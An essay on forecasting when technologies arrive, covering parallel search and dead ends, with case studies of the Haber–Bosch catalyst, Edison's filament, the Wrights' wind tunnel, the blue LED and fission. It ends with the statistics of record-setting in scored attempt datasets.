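# How exploration rates and dead ends shape forecasts of when a technology will arrive

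## How does searching for a technology determine when it arrives?

Before a technology exists, someone has to find a way to build it, and most of the ways people try do not work. The arrival date depends largely on how long that search takes. Anyone who forecasts that a vaccine or a new kind of reactor will arrive in fifteen years is therefore assuming something about how inventors search, even if they never state the assumption.

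One common view is that inventors succeed by trying many things, nearly all of which fail. Thomas Edison reputedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of the electric lamp before concentrating on a carbonised one. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, and took only five of them further. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, by the economist Scherer (2011), describes both cases. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in Gwern's essay *Timing Technology*, thought the bicycle came about in the same way, after thousands of odd models, and that nobody could have designed it from theory. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell generalised this into a theory of "blind variation and selective retention", in which people produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do.

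The other view is that inventions come from targeted insight. The economist Arthur (2007) points out in *The structure of invention* that radar came from linking a need, detecting distant aircraft, to an effect, the reflection of radio waves from metal, and not from random changes to the radio circuits of the 1930s. In his view, inventing consists of making such links. An inventor may start with a need and look for an effect that could meet it, or start with a newly discovered effect and see a use for it. Either way, the idea then needs working parts, and each part can pose a smaller problem of the same kind.

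Few inventions fit either view perfectly. Arthur grants that some take years of trial while others appear fully formed. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) places ideas on a scale of "sightedness". The score is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how readily the idea comes to mind, how useful it is, and how well its author knew its usefulness in advance. An idea that comes at once and works perfectly, but that its author held only as a hunch, scores about 0.5.

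The choice between the two views matters to forecasters because it affects how much they should expect extra effort to help. Suppose twenty years of work have produced nothing. If invention is mostly trial and error, those years have at least ruled out some approaches, and more money will bring the technology sooner by paying for more tries. If the technology depends on an insight, more tries of the old kind will help little, but success could come quickly once somebody has the right idea. Forecasters often predict correctly what will be invented but misjudge when. *Timing Technology* gives the example of virtual reality, which people foresaw in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough.

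### The terms

An attempt is one try, successful or not, at solving a problem or beating the best result so far. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) defines progress precisely for problems that have a score. The *n*th attempt sets a record if it scores higher than every earlier attempt, and the waiting time is the number of further attempts until the next record.

An approach, or route, is a general way of trying to build something, and it can include many attempts. When the United States needed fissionable material for an atomic bomb, officials first backed five approaches, each expected to cost about $100 million. A dead end is an approach that cannot reach the goal however much effort it gets. An approach that has merely failed so far may not be one. One of the five wartime approaches, separating uranium in centrifuges, proved intractable, and officials cancelled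 its production plant in November 1942. But centrifuge separation was not a dead end, since according to Scherer it later became the preferred method of low-income nations.

The exploration rate is the number of new approaches people try per unit of time. It can be low even in a well-funded field, because most of the money may go to existing approaches. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, called trying new approaches exploration and using existing ones exploitation. Both draw on the same scarce resources, but exploitation brings returns sooner and with more certainty. Each success at a familiar activity also makes people better at it, which makes unfamiliar alternatives look worse. March concluded that organisations that learn from experience tend to drift towards exploitation, which harms them in the long run. A field's total budget is therefore a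 poor guide to its exploration rate.

A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2025) build an economic model of search that starts from a prior. Their motivating example is malaria. Alphonse Laveran traced the disease to a parasite in 1880, but researchers did not know whether it spread through soil, water or a living host until Ronald Ross showed in 1897 that mosquitoes carried it. In the model, an innovation is feasible with prior probability *p*. If it is feasible, exactly one project leads to it and all the others are dead ends. When every project tested so far has failed and a share *m* remains untested, the probability that the innovation is feasible has fallen to *mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*). A forecaster who began at 50% and has searched half the projects without success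 should now be at one third.

### A worked example

Suppose each approach to some technology has a 5% chance of being sound, a team needs two years to judge one, and four teams work at once on different approaches.

If a single team went through the approaches one by one, it would need 1/0.05 = 20 of them on average to reach a sound one. Nineteen dead ends would come first, and the search would last 40 years. With four teams, the chance that all four approaches in a batch fail is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so a batch contains at least one sound approach 18.5% of the time. The expected wait is the length of a batch divided by that chance:

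2 / (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 10.8 years.

The share of dead ends has not changed, but the teams get through them four at a time. The table changes one of the three inputs at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance that a batch holds a sound approach | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 10.8 years |
| 10% of approaches are sound | 34.4% | 5.8 years |
| 1% of approaches are sound | 3.9% | 50.8 years |
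| One year to judge an approach | 18.5% | 5.4 years |
| Four years to judge an approach | 18.5% | 21.6 years |
| One approach at a time | 5.0% | 40 years |
| Eight approaches at once | 33.7% | 5.9 years |
| Sixteen approaches at once | 56.0% | 3.6 years |

Insight changes the share of sound approaches among those left to test. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, argue that inventors who draw on science go more directly to useful combinations and avoid fruitless paths. If a theory let the teams rule out ten of every nineteen dead ends without testing them, the share of sound approaches among the rest would double to 10%, and the expected wait would fall to 5.8 years. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* compares inventors without a theory to guide them to climbers in fog in the Alps, who walk uphill until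 they are stuck on a minor peak and cannot see the higher ones. Even an approximate map helps them. But a theory that rules out the sound approaches lengthens the search.

Quicker testing shortens the time needed to judge an approach, and the wait is exactly proportional to that time. Halving it therefore shortens the wait slightly more here than doubling either of the other inputs. Tests within one search can differ a great deal, though. In the malaria case, examining soil samples took little work, while dissecting living hosts took a lot. A sensible researcher does the easier tests first, so a search may slow down as it goes on.

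More money and people allow more approaches to be tried at once, but the returns diminish. Going from one team to four saves 29 years, while going from eight to sixteen saves a little over two. The wait can't fall below the two years it takes to judge a single batch, however many teams there are. Adding teams adds relatively little to the total work. A lone team tries 20 approaches on average before it is done, and sixteen teams try about 29 between them, because some of the work in the last batch turns out to be unnecessary. The larger difficulty is paying for sixteen teams in the same year.

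Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked on this problem during the Cold War. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects above all when the advance sought was large, when nobody knew which alternative was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer describes a later example of Nelson's, about a fighter aircraft. A prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the aircraft takes 58 months and costs $90 million on average. With two, it takes 50.8 months and costs $88 million, so the second prototype saves more money than it costs. Scherer adds an option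 that Nelson left out: building up to three prototypes in sequence and stopping at the first good one. This lowers the cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months.

### The spread around the average

In the worked example, the expected wait of 10.8 years is a poor guide to how long any single search will take. Nearly one search in five ends with the first batch, after two years, and more than half are over by year eight. About one in eight is still going after twenty years and forty dead ends. Chance alone can produce a search that long, with the share of sound approaches still at 5%.

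It also takes far more than 20 approaches to be reasonably sure of success. Scherer calculated the cheapest schedule for a 95% chance of at least one success over six periods, if each project has a 5% chance of succeeding. The schedule was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects, 60 in all. It starts with few projects because an early success would make the later ones unnecessary. Four teams that each take two years to test an approach would need thirty years to test 60, nearly three times the average wait.

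The spread is this wide because failed attempts don't bring success any closer. Statisticians describe such waits with a hazard rate, the chance that success comes in the next short period given that it has not come yet. In the example, this rate is constant at 18.5% per batch, so a team that has failed for twenty years has the same expected wait, 10.8 years, as a team that starts today.

When time is continuous rather than divided into batches, a constant hazard rate produces an exponential waiting time. If the hazard rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ. *Exponential*, an entry in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, gives the median as 0.693/λ and the variance as 1/λ², so the standard deviation equals the average. Half of all waits are shorter than about 70% of the average, and a minority of long waits pull the average up.

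Very long waits are rare under a constant hazard rate. Only about one exponential wait in 22,000 lasts more than ten times the average. Such waits are much more likely when the distribution of waiting times is heavy-tailed. One such distribution has the same average of 10.8 years, but the chance of still waiting after *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/10.8)². Half of these waits end within four and a half years, sooner than in the exponential case, but one in 121 lasts more than ten times the average. The hazard rate also falls over time, so after twenty years without success, the expected further wait has risen from 10.8 years to 30.8 years.

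This curve is a mild case, since its tail thins out as fast as any that Yin and Wang report for gaps between records in nine fields of science and technology. They also found that the longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next one, which would not happen with a constant hazard rate. They measured waits in attempts, and their records are improvements on something that already works, so the result applies to the first arrival of a new technology only by analogy.

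A forecaster who doesn't know the hazard rate can end up with a heavy-tailed forecast even if the true rate is constant. Each dead end suggests that sound approaches are rarer than the forecaster had thought, and there may be none at all. Benkert and Letina show that a rational researcher in their model who starts searching never stops until the innovation is found, and that with probability at least 1 − *p* it never is. The average wait is then infinite, however small the doubt about feasibility. A forecaster with any such doubt is better off giving a median, or the chance of arrival by a certain year.

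### What the example leaves out

Once the search has found a sound approach, developing it into a usable technology takes additional time. In Nelson's aircraft example, even the good design needs another 20 months of development after the prototype has shown that it is good.

The example's expected wait of 10.8 years also depends on teams always judging an approach correctly after two years of work. Real failures are often ambiguous, and if teams wrongly gave up half of the sound approaches they tried, the expected wait would rise to nearly 21 years. The estimate also depends on each approach succeeding or failing independently. Scherer warns that an organisation running several trials may favour the same broad technical ideas in all of them, and if the four approaches in each batch always succeeded or failed together, four teams would be no faster than one. Finally, the estimate depends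 on no team repeating another's failure. Rivals who keep their results to themselves will probably repeat some, and if two of the four teams were always retrying approaches that had already failed, the expected wait would be about 20.5 years.

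## Do technologies come from many failed attempts or from targeted insight?

In the worked example, every approach was equally likely to be sound, and a failure ruled out only the approach tried. Inventors usually learn more than that from a failure, and they rarely choose their next attempt from equally promising options. Laboratory records, patents and participants' accounts of five inventions give some idea of how much inventors learn from failures and how much they still have to find by testing.

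### The ammonia catalyst

Around 1900, farmers got most of their nitrogen fertiliser from Chilean saltpetre and from a by-product of coking coal. Chemists wanted to make ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen, but several had tried and failed. Henry Le Chatelier, who first suggested doing it under high pressure, gave up after a laboratory explosion, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*. Wilhelm Ostwald also failed, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's account of Fritz Haber, who worked on the problem from 1903 to 1909.

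Haber and his co-workers established where to look by measuring how much ammonia the gas mixture can hold at a given temperature and pressure. Raising the pressure increases that amount and raising the temperature reduces it, so the process needed high pressure and a catalyst that was active at a moderate temperature. In July 1909 Haber and Robert Le Rossignol demonstrated a small apparatus that made ammonia continuously with an osmium catalyst.

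Osmium was too scarce for industrial use. The world's supply was only a few kilograms according to Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, and 80 kilograms according to Ertl (2018). Uranium also worked, but oxygen and water spoiled it. The German chemical company BASF had taken on Haber's process and put Carl Bosch in charge of it. The company needed another catalyst, and Alwin Mittasch directed the search.

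The figure usually given for this search is 20,000. Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, writes of more than 20,000 materials and mixtures, while Bosch writes of 20,000 tests, which is a weaker claim because one material could be tested several times. Most of the testing must have come after the main discovery, and much of that later work went into improving an already good catalyst. Bosch quotes a BASF patent of 22 April 1910, 42 weeks after Haber's demonstration, that already explains why mixing other substances into the metal makes a better catalyst. Johnson puts the laboratory's capacity at 50 to 100 materials a week, so it could have tested at most about 4,200 by then.

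Mittasch chose materials using what he had learned from an earlier project. From 1904 he had worked with Bosch on a different route to nitrogen compounds, through cyanides and nitrides, which BASF abandoned in 1909. According to Beer's biographical entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, he assumed that the metal catalyst briefly forms a nitride, and he remembered that nitrides form best in the presence of certain stable oxides. He therefore tried metals with oxides added. Haber told BASF's board in 1910 that chemists had tried pure iron hundreds of times, and that it had finally worked when impure.

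The nitride idea gave Mittasch a reason to add something to the metal, but didn't indicate what or how much. Johnson sees no way Mittasch could have found out except by making and testing each possibility. A material from a Swedish iron ore turned out to work well, and BASF settled on iron with oxides of aluminium and potassium. Almost all plants still use this type of catalyst, according to Ertl, although chemists took decades to work out the mechanism. Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports new findings on what the additives do, more than a century after BASF chose them.

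BASF solved the reaction vessel problem differently. Its first two steel tubes, with walls about 30 millimetres thick, burst after 80 hours. Bosch's team suspected the nitrogen but found no trace of it in the damaged metal. Under the microscope, they saw that hydrogen had entered the steel and removed its carbon. They tried to avoid overheating, considered insulating the tubes from inside, and tested other metals as protection, but none of this solved the problem. Bosch then reasoned that the wall had two functions, holding the pressure and keeping the gas in, and that separate parts could perform them. He put a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong jacket and drilled holes in the jacket so that any hydrogen that seeped through the lining could escape harmlessly. The first converter of this design, built in March 1911, worked. The plant at Oppau opened in 1913, five years after the company's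 work began, according to BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant*.

### Edison's filament

Edison's lamp is the standard example of invention through failure, but the numbers quoted for it are unreliable. The saying about 10,000 ways that won't work seems to come from a story about a storage battery. In Frank Dyer and Thomas Martin's 1910 biography of Edison, his associate Walter Mallory recalls finding him at work on the battery after more than 9,000 experiments. When Mallory sympathised with him over the lack of results, Edison answered that he had plenty, since he now knew several thousand things that would not work.

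Edison said in 1890 that he had formed 3,000 theories about the lamp and that experiments confirmed two of them. He later spoke of testing 6,000 plant materials. Both numbers are his own recollections and may be exaggerated, since he tended to embellish his stories. Scherer's reputed figure of 1,600 materials is no more reliable.

Edison took up electric lighting in the autumn of 1878 and spent about a year testing mostly platinum and similar metals. Platinum has to be close to its melting point to glow brightly, so he built regulators that cut the current before the wire melted, but he never made a platinum lamp he could sell. In October 1879 his team went back to carbon, which earlier inventors had tried. On 22 October a lamp with a filament of carbonised cotton thread burned for about 13½ hours.

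By then Edison had narrowed the search with a calculation about copper. He wanted to light whole districts from a central station, and the copper wires would be the main expense. A lamp that runs at twice the voltage needs half the current for the same power. Because the power lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, the loss falls to a quarter, or the wire can contain a quarter of the copper for the same loss. Such a lamp needs a high resistance, and therefore a long, thin filament. This let Edison rule out thick carbon rods, which most earlier inventors had used, without testing them.

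Edison's year of work on platinum also contributed to the carbon lamp. He found that gas trapped in the metal weakened it, so he improved his vacuum pumps to draw the gas out. Carbon burns up if even a little oxygen remains in the bulb, so the better vacuum made the carbon lamp practical.

The mass testing came later, to improve a lamp that already worked. Edison's team replaced the thread filament with cardboard within weeks, and in 1880 they began trying plant fibres of every kind and sent agents to Asia and South America to look for more. They chose bamboo, which lasted around 1,200 hours. The figure of 6,000 plants, if it is anywhere near right, refers to these later tests.

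### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright began in 1899 by deciding that the unsolved problem of flight was control, and they designed wings that the pilot could twist to steer. But the glider they flew in 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

Their formula multiplied four numbers: the area of the wing, the square of the airspeed, a coefficient for air pressure that engineers had used since the eighteenth century, and a figure for the wing's shape from a table by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The last two came from other people, and either could be wrong. With another full-size glider, they could have tested only one more wing, a year later.

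In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a wooden wind tunnel six feet long, with small balances that measured the lift and drag of model wings. By December they had quickly tested up to 200 shapes and carefully measured about four dozen. From the glider and tunnel results they concluded that the accepted pressure coefficient, 0.005, should be about 0.0033. That error accounts for roughly half of the shortfall in their gliders' lift. The rest came mostly from applying Lilienthal's figures, which were sound for his wings, to wings of a different shape.

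This was trial and error, but the brothers knew from the formula what to measure, and each trial took minutes instead of a season. In the terms of the worked example, they cut the time needed to judge an approach by a factor of thousands. They could not settle everything in the tunnel. In 1902 they made between 700 and 1,000 glides, found that a fixed tail could send the machine spinning into the ground, and replaced it with a movable rudder. After the first powered flights in December 1903, they needed two more seasons of crashes and alterations before they could stay up for half an hour.

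### The blue light-emitting diode

A light-emitting diode joins an n-type semiconductor, which has spare electrons, to a p-type semiconductor, which has gaps for electrons to fall into. The colour of the light depends on how much energy the electrons lose when they fall. Engineers had red diodes in 1962, but blue light needs a larger energy drop, and only a few materials made that possible.

Researchers pursued three materials for blue light-emitting diodes. Silicon carbide diodes went on sale in 1989, but the material's electrons release most of their energy as heat, so it was a dead end in the strict sense for bright lamps. Gallium nitride looked promising when the American company RCA grew crystals of it in 1969, but RCA made only dim diodes, never produced a p-type layer, and stopped in the mid-1970s. Most laboratories then reasonably preferred zinc selenide. Crystal defects were known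 to suppress light emission, and zinc selenide grows with few defects on a readily available base, whereas gallium nitride grown on sapphire has many.

At Nagoya, Isamu Akasaki and his student Hiroshi Amano kept working on gallium nitride. By his own count, Amano made more than 1,500 attempts to grow a good crystal. In 1985, when a faulty furnace would not reach its normal temperature, he tried laying down a thin film of aluminium nitride first, and the gallium nitride grew smoothly on top of it. Luck also helped with the p-type layer. Amano noticed that the beam of an electron microscope made his samples glow more brightly, and in 1989 he and Akasaki used an electron beam to make magnesium-doped gallium nitride p-type.

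Shuji Nakamura, at the small Japanese company Nichia, spent well over a year rebuilding his growth reactor by hand. In 1992 he showed that simple heating could replace the electron beam, because hydrogen left over from the growth process had been disabling the magnesium. Nichia announced a bright blue diode in 1993. Nakamura later recalled that at a Japanese conference in 1992, about 500 people attended the talks on zinc selenide, while fewer than ten attended those on gallium nitride.

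The rule about defects was right for the materials physicists had used to establish it, but it led most of the field away from the material that worked, gallium nitride, which shines brightly despite its defects. Scientific guidance speeds up a search only if it holds for cases nobody has tried yet.

### From the neutron to the chain reaction

In the nuclear case, the targeted insight came first and was of little practical use for five years. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself and release energy on a huge scale. He patented the idea, but he did not know which element to use. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and both failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to ask the British Admiralty, which held the patent, to withdraw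 it.

Other physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded the elements with neutrons one after another, starting with the lightest. The first few did not become radioactive, but 37 of the 63 elements they examined did. Uranium gave a confusing mixture of radioactive products, and Fermi concluded that he had probably made new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but no one, including her, tested this. Groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris worked on the supposed heavy elements for more than four years.

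Researchers were already producing fission but misinterpreting the results, so more experiments of the same kind did not help. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann exposed the error in the same week as Szilard's letter, when they proved by careful chemistry that one of the products was barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Within days, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split.

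Progress was then quick. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that each fission releases more than one neutron, so uranium was the element Szilard had been looking for. Physicists still had to find a material to slow the neutrons, purify it and arrange it around the fuel. In the autumn of 1942, the Chicago group built sixteen trial piles of graphite and uranium in two months. Its full-size reactor sustained a chain reaction on 2 December.

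### Blind variation

In Campbell's theory, variations are blind if a correct one is no more likely to turn up at a given point than an incorrect one, and if people do not use the direction of their last error to correct the next try. Blind variations need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the whole sky is blind in this sense, although it moves in a regular pattern. Fermi's element-by-element search was also blind. The Wrights were not searching blindly when they adjusted their glider after a bad flight, because they based the changes on how it had crashed.

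Campbell knew that people take short cuts, but he saw these as knowledge produced by earlier blind variation. He thought that any new search beyond that knowledge had to be blind again. The ammonia catalyst fits this account well. Mittasch's hint about oxides came from five years of work on a route that BASF gave up, and it left open which oxide to use.

Simonton also scores ideas for creativity, using the same three numbers whose product gives sightedness:

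creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*).

An idea may prove fully useful (*u* = 1) even though it was unlikely to come to mind (*p* = 0.2) and its inventor had little reason to trust it (*v* = 0.1). Such an idea scores 0.02 for sightedness and 0.72 for creativity. An idea that everyone would have had and known to be right scores 1 for sightedness and 0 for creativity. A useless idea scores 0 on both. Inventors cannot tell creative ideas from useless ones before testing them, so Simonton expects creative people to produce many failures.

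The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected in 1998 that experts' ideas are mostly sighted, because experts know which directions are promising. The dispute is partly about what counts as blind. If any uncertainty about the outcome makes an idea blind, then Bosch's lining was partly blind too, since he still had to build it to be sure, and almost no evidence could count against the theory. The theory is more useful if it treats blindness as a matter of degree, but nobody can measure how confident Bosch was in 1911. It therefore gives forecasters good terms for describing a search but no numbers for a particular one.

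### Patents as a record of search

Another tradition treats invention as recombination, or putting existing components together in new ways. Its advantage is that researchers can count combinations. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) uses US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new in each invention with one or more technology codes, from a list that has grown to about 161,000. When examiners add a code, they also reclassify the older patents it applies to, so the labels stay consistent over two centuries.

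About 77% of the patents have at least two codes. After about 1870, new codes became much rarer relative to patents, but new combinations kept pace with the number of patents throughout. Roughly 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes, and the other 40% reused an existing one. Youn and colleagues call so much reuse "inconsistent with a random search". They estimate that, with 10,000 codes to draw from, the chance of randomly drawing the same combination twice is about one in 10,000.

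Their result rules out inventors who draw from all possible combinations with equal probability, but hardly anyone thinks inventors work that way. It is weaker evidence against blind search in Campbell's sense, because the data cover only granted patents. Suppose a million combinations are possible, 1,000 of them work, and inventors try combinations at random and patent the ones that work. Their first 1,000 patents would cover only about 632 different combinations. The other 37% of the patents would reuse an earlier combination, so selection alone can produce a reuse rate close to the real one.

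Youn and colleagues partly anticipate this argument. They point out that random draws from a restricted set would spread use fairly evenly across combinations, whereas in the patent record a few combinations recur very often and most hardly at all. The share of new combinations would also fall as inventors used up the ones that work, but it stays near 60%. Both facts count against the simplest version of blind search, but they don't rule out a version in which some combinations are much easier to get working than others and new technologies keep adding to the supply of combinations. To distinguish that version from targeted insight, a researcher would need data on failed patent applications and on experiments that never led to an application.

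The codes are also limited because they describe only what is new in an invention. An invention that repeats a combination of codes may be a small but patentable refinement, or a quite different device that happens to get the same codes. The data don't show how long any inventor searched.

Patents also offer a rough test of search guided by science, since many cite research papers. In *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions*, Ke, Teng and Min (2024) studied 3.7 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2009, one in eight of which cited a scientific paper. Those patents received 49% more citations over ten years than comparable patents that cited none. Among patents that cited earlier patents, citing science raised the chance of being in the top 5% for their field and year from 5% to 9.8%.

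Ke and colleagues read this as support for Fleming and Sorenson's idea of science as a map, but other explanations also fit. The comparison controls for field, year, team size and technical breadth, but not for funding, and well-funded laboratories may both read more papers and produce better inventions. Citations also measure how much later inventors used a patent, not how many dead ends came before it. Ke and colleagues cite a survey of licensed university inventions in which about 75% were no more than a proof of concept and manufacturers knew how to make only 8%, so most of the testing was still to come even where science had guided the inventor.

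### Searches that left no history

All five cases ended in success, which is why historians know so much about them. If gallium nitride had never worked as a light source, few people would have heard of Amano's 1,500 attempts. A simple calculation shows how much this survivorship bias can distort the evidence.

If 100 teams search separately, each approach has a 5% chance of working, and each team gives up after 20 failures, about 64 teams will succeed. On average, the successful teams will find a working approach on about their ninth try. A historian who studied only those teams would estimate the chance per approach at about 11%, more than twice the true figure. The historian would miss about 720 dead ends from the other 36 searches.

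The same bias makes insight look more reliable in a collection of successes than it was at the time, because historians call an idea an insight after it has worked. Laboratories that chose zinc selenide also had a clear idea that narrowed their search, and their scientific argument was better than Akasaki's. If zinc selenide had won, the matching of crystals would now be the famous insight. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a reasoned plan for powered flight, supported by successful unmanned models, but his full-size machine fell into the Potomac twice in the autumn of 1903.

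Folklore, by contrast, can exaggerate the number of failed attempts. More failures make a better story about perseverance, so people repeat the largest number available, as they have with Edison.

Wider surveys of inventions have the same problem. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that experts nearly always disagreed about which methods would work until one did. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to be viable, and doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin largely caused a ten-year delay. The blue diode and fission fit the pattern. But Korzekwa's examples came mostly from a crowd-sourced list of suspected jumps in progress, and Korzekwa gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the essay's four patterns is mostly wrong. The essay gets some details wrong, such as dating the Haber process to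 1920, seven years after the Oppau plant opened. Expert disagreement is also weak evidence that success is near, since experts presumably disagree just as much in fields where nothing ever works.

### Finding the region and finding the point

In most of these cases, insight narrowed the search, and trial and error then found what worked. Haber's measurements and Mittasch's assumption pointed to metals with additives under high pressure, and thousands of tests then identified the catalyst. Edison's calculation about copper showed that he needed a thin filament of high resistance, and his team found bamboo by testing plants. The discovery of fission pointed to uranium, and the Chicago physicists found a workable arrangement by building piles.

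A recent search for a greener way to make ammonia has the same structure. New Atlas reports that chemists at the University of New South Wales chose 13 metals that past research had shown to have useful properties. Those metals can form 8,191 combinations, and a machine-learning system picked 23 as worth testing. At BASF's top rate of 100 materials a week, testing all the combinations would have taken about a year and a half, while testing the 23 would have taken less than two days.

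The split between insight and testing is not always this clear. Bosch's lining needed almost no search once he had thought of it. In the work on the blue diode, chance discoveries came during testing and made the next stage of testing possible. The ideas that narrowed the search often came from earlier failures. Mittasch's came from the nitride route, and the Wrights' came from a glider that produced too little lift. Someone who looked only at the failures would have missed that they were making the next idea more likely.

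Forecasters would like to know how long each part takes. The table gives one reading of the dates.

| Search | Start | Narrowing idea | Working result | Years before the idea | Years after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 1903, Haber begins | 1909, high-pressure apparatus | 1913, first plant | 6 | 4 |
| Lamp | 1878, Edison begins | 1878–79, high resistance | 1879, thread lamp | under 1 | under 1 |
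| Aeroplane | 1899, the Wrights begin | 1901, wind tunnel | 1903, powered flight | 2 | 2 |
| Blue diode | 1969, first good crystals | 1985, aluminium nitride film | 1993, bright diode | 16 | 8 |
| Chain reaction | 1933, Szilard's idea | 1938, fission | 1942, reactor | 5 | 4 |

The work after the idea did not clearly take longer than the search for it in any of the five cases. But other readings are just as defensible. Inventors had been trying to make incandescent lamps since the 1840s, and counting from then would make the search before Edison's idea nearly forty years long. If Szilard's own idea counts as the insight in the nuclear case, there was no wait before it and a nine-year wait after it. In 1934 he would have had good reason to think he had found the right region and only needed to test the elements in it. He could not have known that the element he wanted was already being tested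 in Rome, or that scientists would misread the result for four years.

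## What do large records of attempts show about the gaps between advances?

Nobody kept a full count of the failures behind the five inventions above, but some modern fields keep much better records. Online programming contests, for example, log every entry with its score. Yin and Wang gathered nine collections of scored attempts, with 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks. In all nine, new best scores came in bursts with long gaps between them.

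| Collection | Tasks | Attempts | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI tasks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical computing contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Kaggle data-science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| TopCoder data-science contests | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| MATLAB programming contests | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
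| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

A task is one problem in which every attempt is scored on the same measure. For superconductors, each chemical family is a task, and the score is the temperature below which a material conducts without resistance. A record, as before, is an attempt that beats all earlier ones, and the first attempt always counts as a record. If six attempts score 5, 3, 6, 4, 2 and 9, the first, third and sixth set records. The fifth attempt comes two attempts after the last record and one before the next.

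The collections differ in how many failures they contain. The contest records include bad entries along with good ones. The Protein Data Bank holds structures that researchers finished and deposited, and the AI results come mostly from published papers, so both largely leave out experiments that researchers gave up on.

### Records set by luck alone

Some clustering would occur even if nobody learned anything. Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution of scores. The best of *n* attempts is then equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the latest attempt is a record is 1/*n*. As Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, explains, this holds whatever the distribution looks like. The expected number of records in *n* attempts is therefore

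1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58.

A hundred attempts produce about five records on average, and a million produce about fourteen.

The length of the gaps follows from the same rule. After *n* attempts, the next one fails to set a record with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), the one after that with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and so on. These events are independent, so Godrèche and Luck (2008), in *A record-driven growth process*, multiply the fractions. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and the chance of no record in the next *w* attempts is

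*n* / (*n* + *w*).

A shorter argument gives the same result. The best of all *n* + *w* attempts is equally likely to be in any position, and the next *w* attempts contain no record only if that best attempt is among the first *n*.

After 100 attempts, there is an even chance that the next 100 bring no record, and about one chance in eleven that the next 1,000 bring none. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) notes that very long gaps are so likely that the average wait is infinite. The odds of a given wait depend only on the total number of attempts so far, not on the time since the last record.

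The opposite baseline comes from theories of cultural evolution in which people copy the best solution so far and alter it. If each attempt has the same chance *c* of beating the current best, *n* attempts produce about *cn* improvements, and the chance of *w* failures in a row is (1 − *c*)^*w*. This is the constant hazard rate from the worked example, measured per attempt.

### How the real records differ

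Yin and Wang measured each wait from an arbitrary attempt forward to the next record, which is the wait a forecaster faces. The waits were heavy-tailed in all nine collections. For long waits, the chance of waiting at least *w* attempts fell by a factor of 10 to 100 whenever *w* grew tenfold. The number of attempts since the last record was also a roughly constant share of all attempts so far, so the gaps grew as a task went on. Luck alone could explain these patterns, since independent draws also produce heavy tails.

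A model of independent draws could not explain the number of records, which grew faster than ln *n* in every collection, though more slowly than *n*. For example, the software company MathWorks ran week-long MATLAB contests between 1998 and 2012 in which entrants could see and copy one another's code for most or all of the week. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 6% of entries took the lead. That is roughly 150 new leaders per contest, compared with the eight or so that independent draws would have produced.

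Luck also doesn't explain why long gaps tended to continue. In all nine collections, the time since the last record was positively correlated with the time to the next. With independent draws, the two would be uncorrelated.

Differences between tasks could produce some of this correlation. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of a record at each attempt and the other half have a 1% chance. A task that has gone 50 attempts without a record almost certainly belongs to the second group, so its expected wait is close to 100 attempts, compared with 55 for a task chosen at random. A forecaster who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones should therefore expect a longer wait after a long gap, but would be wrong to conclude that the gap had made progress harder, because each task's chance of a record stays the same.

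### Resets and refinements

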